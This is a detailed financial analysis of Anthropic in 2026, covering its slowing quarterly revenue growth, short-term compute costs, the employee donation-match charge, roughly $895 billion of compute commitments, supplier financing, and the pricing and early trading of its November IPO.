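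The slowdown during the quarter itself was probably sharper. Anthropic's run rate passed $47 billion in May and $65 billion by the end of July, so it was about $58 billion at the end of June. If sales had stopped growing then, third-quarter revenue would have been about $14.5 billion, so growth after June added only about $2.5 billion. By the same calculation, growth during the second quarter, which began at a run rate of $30 billion, added about $4.1 billion.

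Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, reached a similar conclusion in October, after Anthropic told investors that third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. July's run rate of $65 billion means sales of about $5.4 billion that month, so sales could have grown only slightly in August and September. With the final revenue figure, Blodget's method gives growth of about 4% a month. From the end of 2025 to July, the run rate had grown an average of 33% a month. Blodget also noticed that Anthropic hadn't given investors a run rate for September, and suspected that it was unimpressive.

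The next run rate was much higher, at about $81 billion on 31 October. If it had grown by 4% a month to about $70 billion by the end of September, it rose by about 15% in October.

One quarter of slower growth is weak evidence of a trend. Quarterly growth also slowed at the end of 2025, to 48%, just before it jumped to 132%. The second quarter may have been the exception, since revenue rose by two and a half times as many dollars as in the quarter before. But if quarterly revenue rises by $5.4 billion in each of the next two quarters, growth will fall to 32% and then 24%.

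### Why sales grew more slowly

Customers used Anthropic's models more in the third quarter, but price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced the increase in revenue by about $600 million, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Without them, revenue would have increased by about $6.0 billion, still $0.8 billion less than in the second quarter. On that basis, the price cuts and discounts explain about 40% of the difference between the two quarters' increases. This estimate assumes that customers would have used the models just as much at the old prices, and that similar reductions had not held back revenue in the second quarter.

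SaaStr found in the filing that one of the price cuts made a task cost customers about 40% less on Claude Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5. At that price, customers must run two thirds more tasks for Anthropic to earn the same revenue.

The heaviest users may not have added that much work. Ramp, a company that processes business spending, tracks AI purchases at more than 85,000 American firms. The top 1% of those firms, which account for 80% of the spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, spent $9,873 per employee on AI in July. The figure fell 13% in August and recovered to $9,568 in September. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, attributes the slowdown mainly to falling prices for the best models.

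Spending at other firms kept rising, but the median firm paid only $15.70 per employee in September, too little to make up for a pause among the top 1%. Ramp's customers are disproportionately start-ups and technology firms, and its figure for the top 1% is volatile because the group is small. The per-employee figures also cover all AI suppliers, so they are only indirect evidence about Anthropic.

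SaaStr considered summer holidays a minor cause. Anthropic would have needed about 8% more third-quarter revenue to match the second quarter's increase, while the December holidays had lowered quarterly sales by only about 3%. Ramp's data are consistent with a somewhat larger effect, because a 13% dip throughout August would lower the quarter's total by about 4%. But holidays don't explain why September spending was still below July's.

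Anthropic may also have lacked the capacity to serve everyone who wanted to buy. Blodget considered this the most benign explanation, since the sales would only be delayed. Anthropic was certainly short of capacity, or it would not have paid extra for short-term compute. Parekh described another possible sign in early October: Anthropic was ending large customers' discounts once they reached the usage limit in their contracts, so they had to pay more or negotiate a new agreement. However, Anthropic also lowered its prices, which a company has little reason to do if it is turning away a lot of business.

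Competition is a better explanation for the lower prices. Parekh reported that OpenAI was cutting its prices to catch up. The Information's *Software Firms Discount AI to Keep Customers From Anthropic, OpenAI* reported that Amazon, Microsoft, Figma and Workday were also offering new discounts on AI products as customers became choosier. Blodget added that some companies were using cheaper Chinese models for part of their work.

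Anthropic still led on Ramp, where it received 60.5% of spending on AI tokens in the week to 23 October. But OpenAI was gaining customers there faster. In September, the share of Ramp's businesses that paid OpenAI rose by 1.12 percentage points, to 40.6%, while the share that paid Anthropic rose by 0.25 points, to 43.8%.

### Why the operating profit became a loss

Anthropic's operating expenses rose from $10,581 million to $17,523 million, an increase $1,541 million larger than the increase in its revenue. In the table, the third-quarter figures for compute and donation matching come from Caijing. The figures for all other costs, and all the changes, are calculated.

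| $ million | Second quarter | Third quarter | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 11,555 | 16,956 | 5,401 |
| Compute and infrastructure | about 5,555 | about 9,900 | about 4,345 |
| Personnel | 1,857 | 1,711 | −146 |
| Matching employees' donations | in other costs, if any | 1,960 | up to 1,960 |
| All other costs | about 3,170 | about 3,950 | about 780 |
| Operating result | 974 | −567 | −1,541 |

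For each extra dollar of revenue, Anthropic spent 80 cents more on compute. In the second quarter it had spent only 32 cents more.

In the November amendment, which Rijo quotes, Anthropic attributed the loss "primarily" to the donation charge and $5.0 billion of short-term compute. It said this capacity "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year commitments.

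Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, and demand was higher than it had expected, according to *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). On that schedule, it would have ordered its third-quarter capacity between January and September 2025, when its quarterly revenue was at most $1.4 billion. Even in January 2026, it expected no more than $18 billion of revenue for the whole year, but its revenue in the third quarter alone was almost that much.

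The $5.0 billion is the full cost of computers that Anthropic used during the quarter. Only the amount above the multi-year price is a penalty for ordering late, though Deutscher called the whole sum a charge, which makes it sound like a one-off penalty.

Short-term compute made up about half of Anthropic's compute costs in the third quarter. The other half, about $4.9 billion, was less than the company's entire compute cost in the second quarter, so it had probably started renting short-term compute before July. SpaceX's discount on the Colossus complex ended in July, which probably also raised costs, though it is unclear whether Anthropic counts Colossus as short-term compute.

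Anthropic preferred to compare the quarter with the same quarter of 2025. 정 (2026) reports in *앤트로픽, 3분기 순손실 2분기 대비 65% ↓⋯매출 46.7% ↑* that compute costs rose by 382% while revenue rose by 1,127%, which the company presented as an improvement in efficiency. Efficiency did improve over the year, but most of the improvement came in the first half of 2026, and some of it then reversed. Anthropic spent about $1.49 on compute per dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2025, 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026 and 58 cents in the third.

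### How the donation match works

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a programme for donating their shares to charity, according to plan documents cited in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). For each share an employee pledges, Anthropic adds three shares to the donation if the employee is longer-serving and one if they are newer.

Anthropic pays for the match with its own shares, which uses no cash but dilutes existing owners. Weinberg drew attention to this cost in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* in October, after Anthropic had included the expense in figures for prospective investors.

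Charities will have to wait for most of the shares. A lock-up, which is a temporary ban on sales after a listing, prevents many employees from selling or giving away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some of the shares will then go into donor-advised funds, which hold donations until the donor recommends where to send them and don't have to pay out a minimum amount each year.

More charges may follow. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would require about $53 billion in matches at a share price of $95. The $53 billion is 27 times the third-quarter charge, but it is unclear how much Anthropic will record as an expense, or when. At the IPO price of $83, the matches would be worth about $46 billion.

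The third-quarter charge excludes Anthropic's other large charitable plans. The founders have said they will give away 80% of their own shares, which would cost the company nothing. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which it announced in October, after the quarter ended.

### Why adjusted profit rose while its margin fell

Caijing gives adjusted operating income for both quarters, and the amounts for stock-based pay are calculated by subtraction.

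| $ million | Second quarter | Third quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating result | 974 | −567 |
| Donation matching | in the line below, if any | 1,960 |
| Stock-based pay and any other non-cash donations | 1,261 | 1,070 |
| Adjusted operating income | 2,235 | 2,463 |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% from the second quarter to the third, so its adjusted profit rose by 10% even though the margin fell by about 25%. At the second-quarter margin, adjusted profit would have been about $3.3 billion, $0.8 billion more than it was.

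Adjusted profit improved by about 42 cents for each extra dollar of revenue from the first quarter to the second, but by 4 cents from the second to the third. The donation charge does not explain this drop, because adjusted profit excludes it.

Anthropic's operations still brought in cash. Makhana Mornings puts operating cash flow at $6,569 million for the nine months, which leaves about $2.6 billion for the third quarter. That was less than the roughly $3.2 billion total of adjusted operating income and interest, so the timing of payments probably reduced cash flow in the quarter, after probably raising it in the first half.

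### If short-term compute had cost less

The filing describes the extra cost of short-term compute only as significant. The table below illustrates how much it could matter. The 20% and 40% reductions are invented, and everything else stays the same, including the amount of computing and the revenue from it.

| Cost of short-term compute | Operating result, $ million | Adjusted operating income, $ million | Adjusted margin |
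| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5.0 billion, as reported | −567 | 2,463 | 15% |
| $4.0 billion (20% less) | 433 | 3,463 | 20% |
| $3.0 billion (40% less) | 1,433 | 4,463 | 26% |

A reduction of about 11% would have been enough to avoid the operating loss, and one of about 16% would have kept the adjusted margin at 19%.

The loss was small compared with revenue, so several other changes would have eliminated it. Without the donation match, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Without the $600 million of price cuts and discounts, it would have roughly broken even, if customers had bought just as much. The return to a loss is therefore less informative than the fall in the adjusted margin.

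### Temporary shortage or lasting squeeze

According to Nolan, Anthropic presents its high compute costs as temporary and plans to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated infrastructure comes online. Makhana Mornings also attributes the problem to timing, because customers were ready before the cheaper capacity was. Anthropic's earlier projections support this view. Patience reported that the company had told investors to expect $70 billion of revenue in 2028, and by the third quarter of 2026 its annualized revenue was already nearly that high.

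In October, before the public filing, Zhao (2026) argued in Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”* that the squeeze on Anthropic would last. Zhao cited an index showing that Anthropic's token prices had reached a record low, and Ramp data showing that AI use was growing quickly while spending was flat at best. Meanwhile, Meta, Google and Chinese developers were offering models at deep discounts. Zhao concluded that prices were falling faster than Anthropic could turn higher usage into revenue.

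The third-quarter accounts contradict the strong form of that conclusion. Excluding the effect of price reductions, Anthropic's revenue grew by about $6.0 billion, ten times the revenue lost to those reductions. A weaker version is still plausible, in which revenue keeps growing but each sale earns less profit.

Lower prices don't necessarily reduce margins, because a new model may also need less computing. Suppose a task sells for $1.00 and uses 48 cents of compute, the average share in the second quarter. If the price falls to 60 cents and the compute cost falls by the same 40%, to 29 cents, compute still takes 48% of revenue. If the compute cost falls only to 35 cents, compute takes 58%, as it did in the third quarter. The cost might stop at 35 cents because Anthropic had to rent expensive capacity, which would be temporary. It might also stop there because prices were falling faster than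 the cost of running its models, a problem that might last.

Knowing the size of the short-term premium would help settle the question. If the same capacity would have cost about 35% less under multi-year contracts, the premium explains the entire rise in compute from 48% to 58% of revenue. If it would have cost only 10% less, the premium explains less than a third, and the rest must come from lower prices, more training or other causes. "Significantly more" could describe either difference, though a premium well above 10% seems likely for capacity that Anthropic needed urgently.

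The shortage is therefore probably the main reason for the lower margin, but prices remained under pressure after the quarter ended. In November, Anthropic was giving some of its biggest buyers discounts of over 30%, sometimes with credits of up to $2,000 per user, according to *Anthropic Is Offering 30% Discounts to Win Bigger AI Budgets* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises a report by The Information. To get the largest discounts, customers had to prove that they spent a set share of their AI budget with Anthropic.

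These offers are partly meant to get customers to try newer products for people who don't write code, so they may bring in sales Anthropic would otherwise have missed, but they are expensive at its current costs. In the third quarter, after paying for compute, Anthropic had 42 cents of each dollar of revenue left for everything else. If it had sold the same service for 30% less, that 42 cents would have fallen to 12.

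## The $895.4 billion of compute commitments

By early November 2026, Anthropic had signed purchase and lease commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and the infrastructure around it. That is 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Payments run until 2045, and half of the total is due by the end of 2030.

Anthropic has enough money to pay for the first year of these commitments, but paying for later years depends on revenue growth. To keep compute spending at 58% of revenue, as in the third quarter, it needs about $120 billion of revenue in the year to September 2027 and an average of about $200 billion a year from then until the end of 2030.

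### What the total contains

EconoTimes reported that the $895.4 billion combines contracts to buy computing services with leases, including some that Anthropic signed after 30 September and some that had not yet started. About $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months to September 2027 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Almost all of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

Anthropic raised the total to $900.9 billion in its second amendment, on 10 November, with $70.7 billion due in the first twelve months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The calculations below use the figures from the November amendment. Using the newer figures would change the results by less than 2%.

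Smaller totals circulated in October because Anthropic had left the figure blank in the first S-1 and reporters added up individual contracts. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) included estimated payments that Anthropic excludes from its own total. Kahn's total was as much as $750 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026) reported that an earlier draft had listed at least $518 billion with six partners. These totals cover different contracts and periods, so the differences between them don't measure new spending.

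About three quarters of the $895.4 billion is firm. The other $213.8 billion belongs to arrangements that include a right to terminate or that start only if certain conditions are met, such as the supplier securing financing, a site or regulatory approval. For example, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility. Only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion is due by September 2027, so Anthropic has little room to reduce the first year's bill.

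The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic estimates it will pay as capacity arrives, because those contracts do not fix a dollar amount. Most of it, $125 billion to $150 billion by Anthropic's October estimate, is for computing on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, between 2028 and 2031. Zinner reported that the cost depends on prices, how much capacity the suppliers deliver and how they deploy it. If all of it goes ahead, Anthropic will pay more than $1 trillion in total.

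### Why almost none of it is a cost yet

A company records the cost of a service when it uses the service, not when it signs the contract. Suppose a firm agrees in 2026 to lease servers for $10 million a year from 2028 to 2032. Its accounts for 2026 and 2027 show no cost or debt from the lease, only a note disclosing the $50 million commitment. When the servers arrive in 2028, the firm adds the lease to its balance sheet as a liability and starts recording the cost.

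Most of Anthropic's contracts are still at the first stage. By 30 June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not started, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). These leases begin between 2026 and 2028. Its minimum purchase commitments rose from $54.6 billion to $265.6 billion in the same six months. Anthropic's compute costs for the first nine months of 2026 were $18.8 billion, about 2% of the $895.4 billion total.

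Some of the future cost may never be counted in operating income. Accountants treat certain long leases as purchases on credit and record part of the rent as interest, which operating income excludes. If Anthropic's chip leases qualify, its operating results will look better than if it rented the same chips through a cloud company.

### The main contracts

Anthropic's contracts with the three big cloud companies set minimum payments that it owes even if it doesn't use the capacity. The table compares earlier terms with the latest ones, taken from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and, for SpaceX, from Zinner.

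| Supplier | Earlier terms | Latest terms | Until | How Anthropic can leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | at least $114.5 billion (October 2026) | at least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | over $100 billion (April 2026) | at least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | $30 billion (November 2025) | at least $44.9 billion | June 2033 | after a serious breach, or for parts not delivered |
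| SpaceX | $1.25 billion a month (May 2026) | up to $120.5 billion, about $3.1 billion a month | 2029 | on 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, with some exceptions. For example, if it bought only $100 billion of services from Google by July 2033, it would owe another $21.3 billion. Spread evenly over their terms, the three cloud minimums come to about $34 billion a year, half of it for Google.

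Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google was $6.8 billion higher in the November amendment than in the S-1 filed a week earlier. The two companies had continued to amend their agreement through October. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Microsoft has grown by half from the $30 billion AllMind gave in November 2025.

The SpaceX terms have changed the most. In June, *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) described a contract worth more than $40 billion for a single complex, Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic has since signed further agreements and expects SpaceX to deliver the last of the capacity in December. Anthropic will then pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year, more than the three cloud minimums combined.

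SpaceX probably supplied most or all of Anthropic's short-term compute in the third quarter. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on this capacity but did not name the supplier. SpaceX earned $5.028 billion from a customer it calls Customer B, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

At the full rate, SpaceX's compute would cost $9.3 billion a quarter, almost as much as Anthropic's entire compute bill of $9.863 billion for the third quarter. If SpaceX accounts for all the short-term compute and Anthropic's other compute costs stay the same, the quarterly total will be about $14.2 billion in early 2027. For compute to stay at 58% of revenue, quarterly revenue would have to reach $24.4 billion, 44% more than in the third quarter.

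The $69.8 billion due in the first year may include less than Anthropic will actually pay SpaceX. Cape Fear Advisors attributed $45.8 billion of the total to the longer-term contracts and $4.3 billion to the conditional or terminable ones, which leaves $19.7 billion. That is too little to cover a full year of payments to SpaceX, but it roughly matches the payments due before Anthropic could leave the two agreements, one in April 2027 and the other at the end of May. If Anthropic stays until September, it would pay at least $12 billion more for the year.

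The largest single lease is for equipment, with rent of about $125.2 billion over five years, or $25 billion a year, excluding interest. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) lists $161.2 billion of equipment leases from the chip company Broadcom. The largest lease is probably part of that total, since the Broadcom leases also run for five years. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, but did not give a price.

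Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX and Broadcom account for at most $558 billion of the total. The remaining $337 billion or more includes smaller computing suppliers, data-centre buildings and power.

### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic has mostly rented computing capacity from cloud companies, which run the data centres and charge a profit margin. Under a newer approach called Anthropic Direct, it leases the chips itself and places them in dedicated data centres. Forlini reported that partners find the land, power and buildings and manage the sites. Anthropic expects Anthropic Direct to take a growing share of its compute spending. The first site opened in 2026, and much of the $895.4 billion relates to the programme, according to Nolan.

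The programme builds on a plan Anthropic announced in November 2025 to spend $50 billion on data centres in Texas and New York with the developer Fluidstack (Anthropic, 2025).

Under Anthropic Direct, Anthropic commits to buildings and power early, then orders most of the chips when it has a better idea of demand. It runs its models on four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so it can wait to see which offers the best value.

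When a site opens, Anthropic can move work there from short-term compute and let the rental end. It calls this "backfill" in both versions of the S-1. Cape Fear Advisors assumed that Anthropic would drop SpaceX first, which is plausible because the SpaceX contract is Anthropic's most expensive and the easiest to leave.

The savings come with risks that a cloud company would otherwise bear. Global Data Center Hub found that some power and data-centre agreements last 20 years, with prices that rise every year and no limit on the fuel costs Anthropic must cover. The Broadcom chip leases last only five years, so a site could need four sets of chips before its power contract ends. Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of one data-centre operator's power purchases and promised to cover any increase in consumers' electricity prices that its data centres cause.

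The replacement capacity may also arrive late. SpaceX has the same right as Anthropic to end their agreements, and can give notice on the first agreement in January 2027. Anthropic expects to pay for nearly all of its conditional or terminable capacity only after September 2027. If SpaceX found a better use for its chips, Anthropic could lose its main stopgap before the new sites were ready.

Some of the new suppliers are small. According to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic's average annual commitment to the cloud company Nscale is about 23 times Nscale's revenue. In August, *Anthropic's scramble for compute is reshaping how AI labs finance their chips* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also signed a $10 billion agreement with Volta Infra, a start-up that was seven months old. Companies like these must borrow to buy chips, and their lenders often rely on Anthropic's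 promise to pay.

Elon Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost stopped funding companies that earn little outside AI data centres. His claim is weak evidence by itself because he runs SpaceX, which competes with those companies. But Anthropic added a similar warning to the November amendment, saying that suppliers' trouble raising money could delay capacity, reduce it or make it more expensive.

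### What could pay for the commitments

On 30 September, Anthropic had $95.6 billion of cash, $36.3 billion of short-term investments and an unused credit line of $14.8 billion. Nolan put the total at $146.6 billion, 2.1 times the first year's commitments. Based on the final price, the share sale in November added about $66.5 billion before fees. Anthropic planned a separate $26 billion placement alongside it.

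Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $67.8 billion at an annual rate, slightly less than the $69.8 billion due under its compute commitments. Anthropic also has to pay its staff and other bills, so it must either increase its revenue or use its savings.

The next table shows how much revenue Anthropic needs to keep compute at 58% of revenue, as in the third quarter, or return it to 48%, as in the second. It counts only the commitments as compute costs. All figures except the first $69.8 billion are calculations.

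| Period | Commitments per year, $ billion | Revenue needed at 58%, $ billion per year | Revenue needed at 48%, $ billion per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 69.8 | 120 | 145 |
| October 2027 to December 2030, average | 116 | 200 | 242 |
| 2031 to 2045, average | 30 | 51 | 62 |

If Anthropic's quarterly revenue kept rising by $5.4 billion, as it did in the third quarter, the company would bring in $122 billion over the year and reach the first target at 58%. At the same pace, its revenue would average well over $200 billion a year in the second period. It could therefore afford the contracts it has signed without returning to the growth rates of early 2026.

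A sharper slowdown would quickly make the commitments harder to meet. Quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, a drop of about two thirds. Cape Fear Advisors gives two scenarios for the year to September 2027. In the lower one, growth keeps falling by two thirds each quarter and revenue is $81.7 billion. In the higher one, growth stays at 47% a quarter and revenue is $193.6 billion. That year's commitments would take 85% of revenue in the lower scenario and 36% in the higher.

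The schedule shows minimum needs, because Anthropic will probably sign more contracts as it grows. The figure for 2031 to 2045 is low because many of the chip leases will have ended by then, and it leaves out the new ones Anthropic will need.

A harsher test is to assume that revenue stops growing. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's cash costs other than compute are about $18.5 billion a year. Subtracting them from $67.8 billion of annual revenue leaves $49.3 billion a year for compute, or about $210 billion by the end of 2030. The compute commitments for that period exceed this amount by $238 billion. Anthropic's liquidity in September, the proceeds of the share sale and the planned placement total $239 billion, which would cover the shortfall but leave almost nothing at the end of 2030.

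That estimate leaves out interest, tax, equipment purchases and any compute beyond the $895.4 billion. It also assumes that every conditional contract goes ahead and that Anthropic can use its full credit line, which might not be true if its sales had stalled for four years. Still, the money gives Anthropic several years to adjust if growth merely slows.

### Fixed payments and customers who can leave

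Anthropic must pay for most of its compute for years, but many of its customers can leave at short notice. Its $13.8 billion of contracted revenue at the end of September equaled a fifth of the payments due in the next twelve months and 1.5% of all its commitments. Anthropic said in the S-1 that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, Kahn reported.

When compute payments are fixed, they take up a larger share of revenue if sales fall short. Suppose Anthropic expected $120 billion of revenue and $69.8 billion of compute payments, but sales came in 20% lower. Compute would rise from 58% of revenue to 73%. If Anthropic could reduce its payments in line with usage, the share would stay at 58%.

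Anthropic warned that failing to meet certain obligations could trigger defaults under other agreements and endanger its access to essential resources, Franzen reported. Such clauses are common in lending and let a creditor act before others take the remaining money. If Anthropic missed a payment on a chip lease, its banks might be able to withdraw the credit line just when it needed the cash. Suppliers still being paid on time could also demand better terms.

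Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion that Anthropic can request until December 2030, but Google can defer part of the money if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Anthropic has exceeded those targets so far, according to Zinner. The facility is therefore more useful for funding growth than for protecting against a fall in demand.

### Whether capacity has limited sales

Anthropic responds that too little compute has been the larger problem. It wrote in the S-1 that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" and had underestimated its needs. It had also asked cloud companies for more capacity than they were willing to supply. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes how the company scrambled for capacity after unexpected demand for Claude Code and Cowork.

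Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company would lose customers to competitors if it bought too little capacity, but might not earn enough to pay for the capacity if it bought too much. He said Anthropic planned around a low-growth case that it thought it had about a 90% chance of beating.

Anthropic's commitments have since grown roughly in line with sales. At the end of 2025, its minimum purchase commitments and leases that had not yet started totaled about $105 billion, if the two categories do not overlap, or nearly 12 times its run rate of $9 billion. The $895.4 billion was 11 times its run rate of $81 billion at the end of October 2026. Relative to its size, Anthropic is taking about the same risk as when Amodei described the policy, but much more money is at stake and growing at the same pace is harder.

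The capacity argument is convincing for 2026, given how much Anthropic spent on short-term compute. It is less convincing for payments in the 2030s, because a shortage today is weak evidence of demand then. The third quarter's price cuts may also have been a sign of weaker demand. If Anthropic has spare capacity, it could use it to train models, but training brings in no revenue until customers pay to use those models.

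### Whether the money moves in a circle

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are both investors in Anthropic and suppliers to it, and many of the other suppliers use Nvidia's chips. The chipmakers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix took part in the May funding round. Critics of such arrangements argue that suppliers are paying for their own sales, because they give money to an AI company that buys their products and then report the purchases as revenue.

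One way to test this is to compare the most each supplier has agreed to provide with the least Anthropic has agreed to spend. The Amazon figure is Smalera's and includes Amazon's investments since 2023. The Google figure covers only the March 2026 agreement, under which Google has already bought about $10 billion of shares. The percentages are calculated.

| Supplier | Maximum financing, $ billion | Anthropic's minimum payments or leases, $ billion | Financing as a share of payments |
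| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 33 | 110.0 | 30% |
| Google | 30 | 121.3 | 25% |
| Microsoft | 5 | 44.9 | 11% |
| Broadcom | 42 | 161.2 | 26% |
| Total | 110 | 437.4 | 25% |

Even if these suppliers provide all the money they have offered, at least three quarters of the payments must come from elsewhere. So far, most of the money has come from customers. Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, after paying for compute. Suppliers also buy Claude for their own use, but no single customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue in that period. The claim that suppliers are funding Anthropic's sales or its current compute spending is therefore mostly wrong.

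Broadcom's financing fits the charge better, because Broadcom is in effect lending Anthropic the money to be its customer, at a high interest rate. It has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic, which Anthropic can use only to pay rent on the equipment it leases from Broadcom. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) explains that no cash changes hands when Anthropic issues a note. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% during a breach, and Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter. At 9%, a $1 billion rent payment made this way would grow to a debt of $1.56 billion after five years.

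A separate company bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom also guarantees $29 billion of that company's $35 billion of debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could bear part of the loss, though it has already profited from supplying the chips.

Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also shareholders, which affects who would lose money in a downturn. On 30 September, Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, more than twice Anthropic's $110.0 billion minimum commitment to Amazon. If Anthropic couldn't pay, Amazon would have a strong reason to offer easier terms, because a default could cost it more on its shares and notes than on the contract. A supplier without a stake, such as a small cloud company with large debts, would have less reason to wait for payment and might not be able to afford to.

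The suppliers that own Anthropic stock have limited formal control because their shares are mainly non-voting. Google's stake is capped at 14.99% and Amazon's at 12%, although each company can waive its own cap. The suppliers' influence comes mainly from their contracts, because they decide how quickly to deliver capacity that Anthropic cannot easily get elsewhere.

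## How investors valued the company in November and December 2026

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. That valuation includes every share that options, awards and convertible notes could create. In August, investors had expected a valuation of about $2 trillion. The shares fell as low as $73.85 within a week of listing, then closed at $121.04 on 3 December.

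The $83 price depends on several more years of very fast growth. Under a model PitchBook published in June, Anthropic would need $530 billion to $700 billion of revenue in 2030, at margins it has yet to reach, to justify that price.

### From $2 trillion to a price range

The August valuation was based on forecast revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, according to a report carried by Euronext, so investors were paying about ten times the sales expected two years later. Avery Marquez of Renaissance Capital, which researches IPOs, told Fortune (2026) that getting close to an operating profit would make the valuation seem less crazy. Anthropic had made an operating profit in the second quarter but a loss in the third.

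By 26 October, the day Anthropic publicly filed its S-1, investors expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). On 10 November, Anthropic set a price range of $70 to $78 a share, which implies a valuation of $1.26 trillion to $1.4 trillion.

Nolan reported that the same filing gave an October run rate of about $81 billion, up from roughly $71 billion in late September. Anthropic was therefore lowering its price while its sales growth was picking up again.

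### Slower growth or falling AI shares

Slower growth may explain part of the first drop, from $2 trillion to the October range, which came before the November sell-off in AI shares. Investors could see the slowdown before the November amendment. The October S-1 gave third-quarter revenue only as a multiple of an earlier quarter's, but Cape Fear Advisors used that to estimate it at about $16.9 billion. On 28 October, Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, attributed the slowdown to OpenAI's gains, a shortage of compute and customers moving to cheaper open models (*The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, 2026).

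The causes of the second drop are harder to separate. Anthropic filed the November amendment on 2 November, the day before the US midterm elections. The Nasdaq fell 5.5% that week as investors worried about stricter regulation of AI and data centres. Major investors then pushed for a valuation closer to $1 trillion, according to Parekh.

The midpoint of the expected valuation range fell 18% from October to November, more than three times as much as the index. But AI shares may have fallen further than the index, and the amendment contained little new information about sales. Its main news was the operating loss and the cost of short-term compute. The general sell-off is more likely than the amendment to have been the main cause of the second drop, but the two events were too close together to be sure.

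A price range is also an imperfect measure of what investors will pay, because companies often set the range low at first to attract orders. Anthropic sold more shares than it had planned, at a price above the range.

### The sale and the first two weeks of trading

Anthropic sold about 980 million shares, 19% more than planned, at 6% above the top of its price range. The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record for an IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

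The banks that ran the sale had an option to buy more shares, and the final total was 1.127 billion shares, sold for $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of that, as Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*, plus $26 billion from seven chip and cloud companies that bought non-voting stock at the same price. The $91.6 billion is about $25 billion more than the planned number of shares would have raised. If revenue stopped growing, Anthropic would therefore have roughly $26 billion left at the end of 2030 after paying its compute commitments, instead of almost nothing.

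The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and briefly traded high enough to value Anthropic at more than $2 trillion. They closed 17% above the IPO price, Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

| Date | Closing price | Change on the day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 November | $97.17 | 17% above the IPO price |
| 20 November | $88.91 | −8.5% |
| 24 November | $81.91 | −6.5% |
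| 30 November | $106.45 | 15.9% |
| 3 December | $121.04 | 8% |

Anthropic's shares at first fell with the market. The Nasdaq lost 10% in the week of the listing, its worst week since early 2020. *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (Moadel, 2026) reports that CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing capacity for AI, were down 8% on the morning of 24 November. But the market doesn't explain the whole fall, because Anthropic's shares had missed a rally in AI shares the day before.

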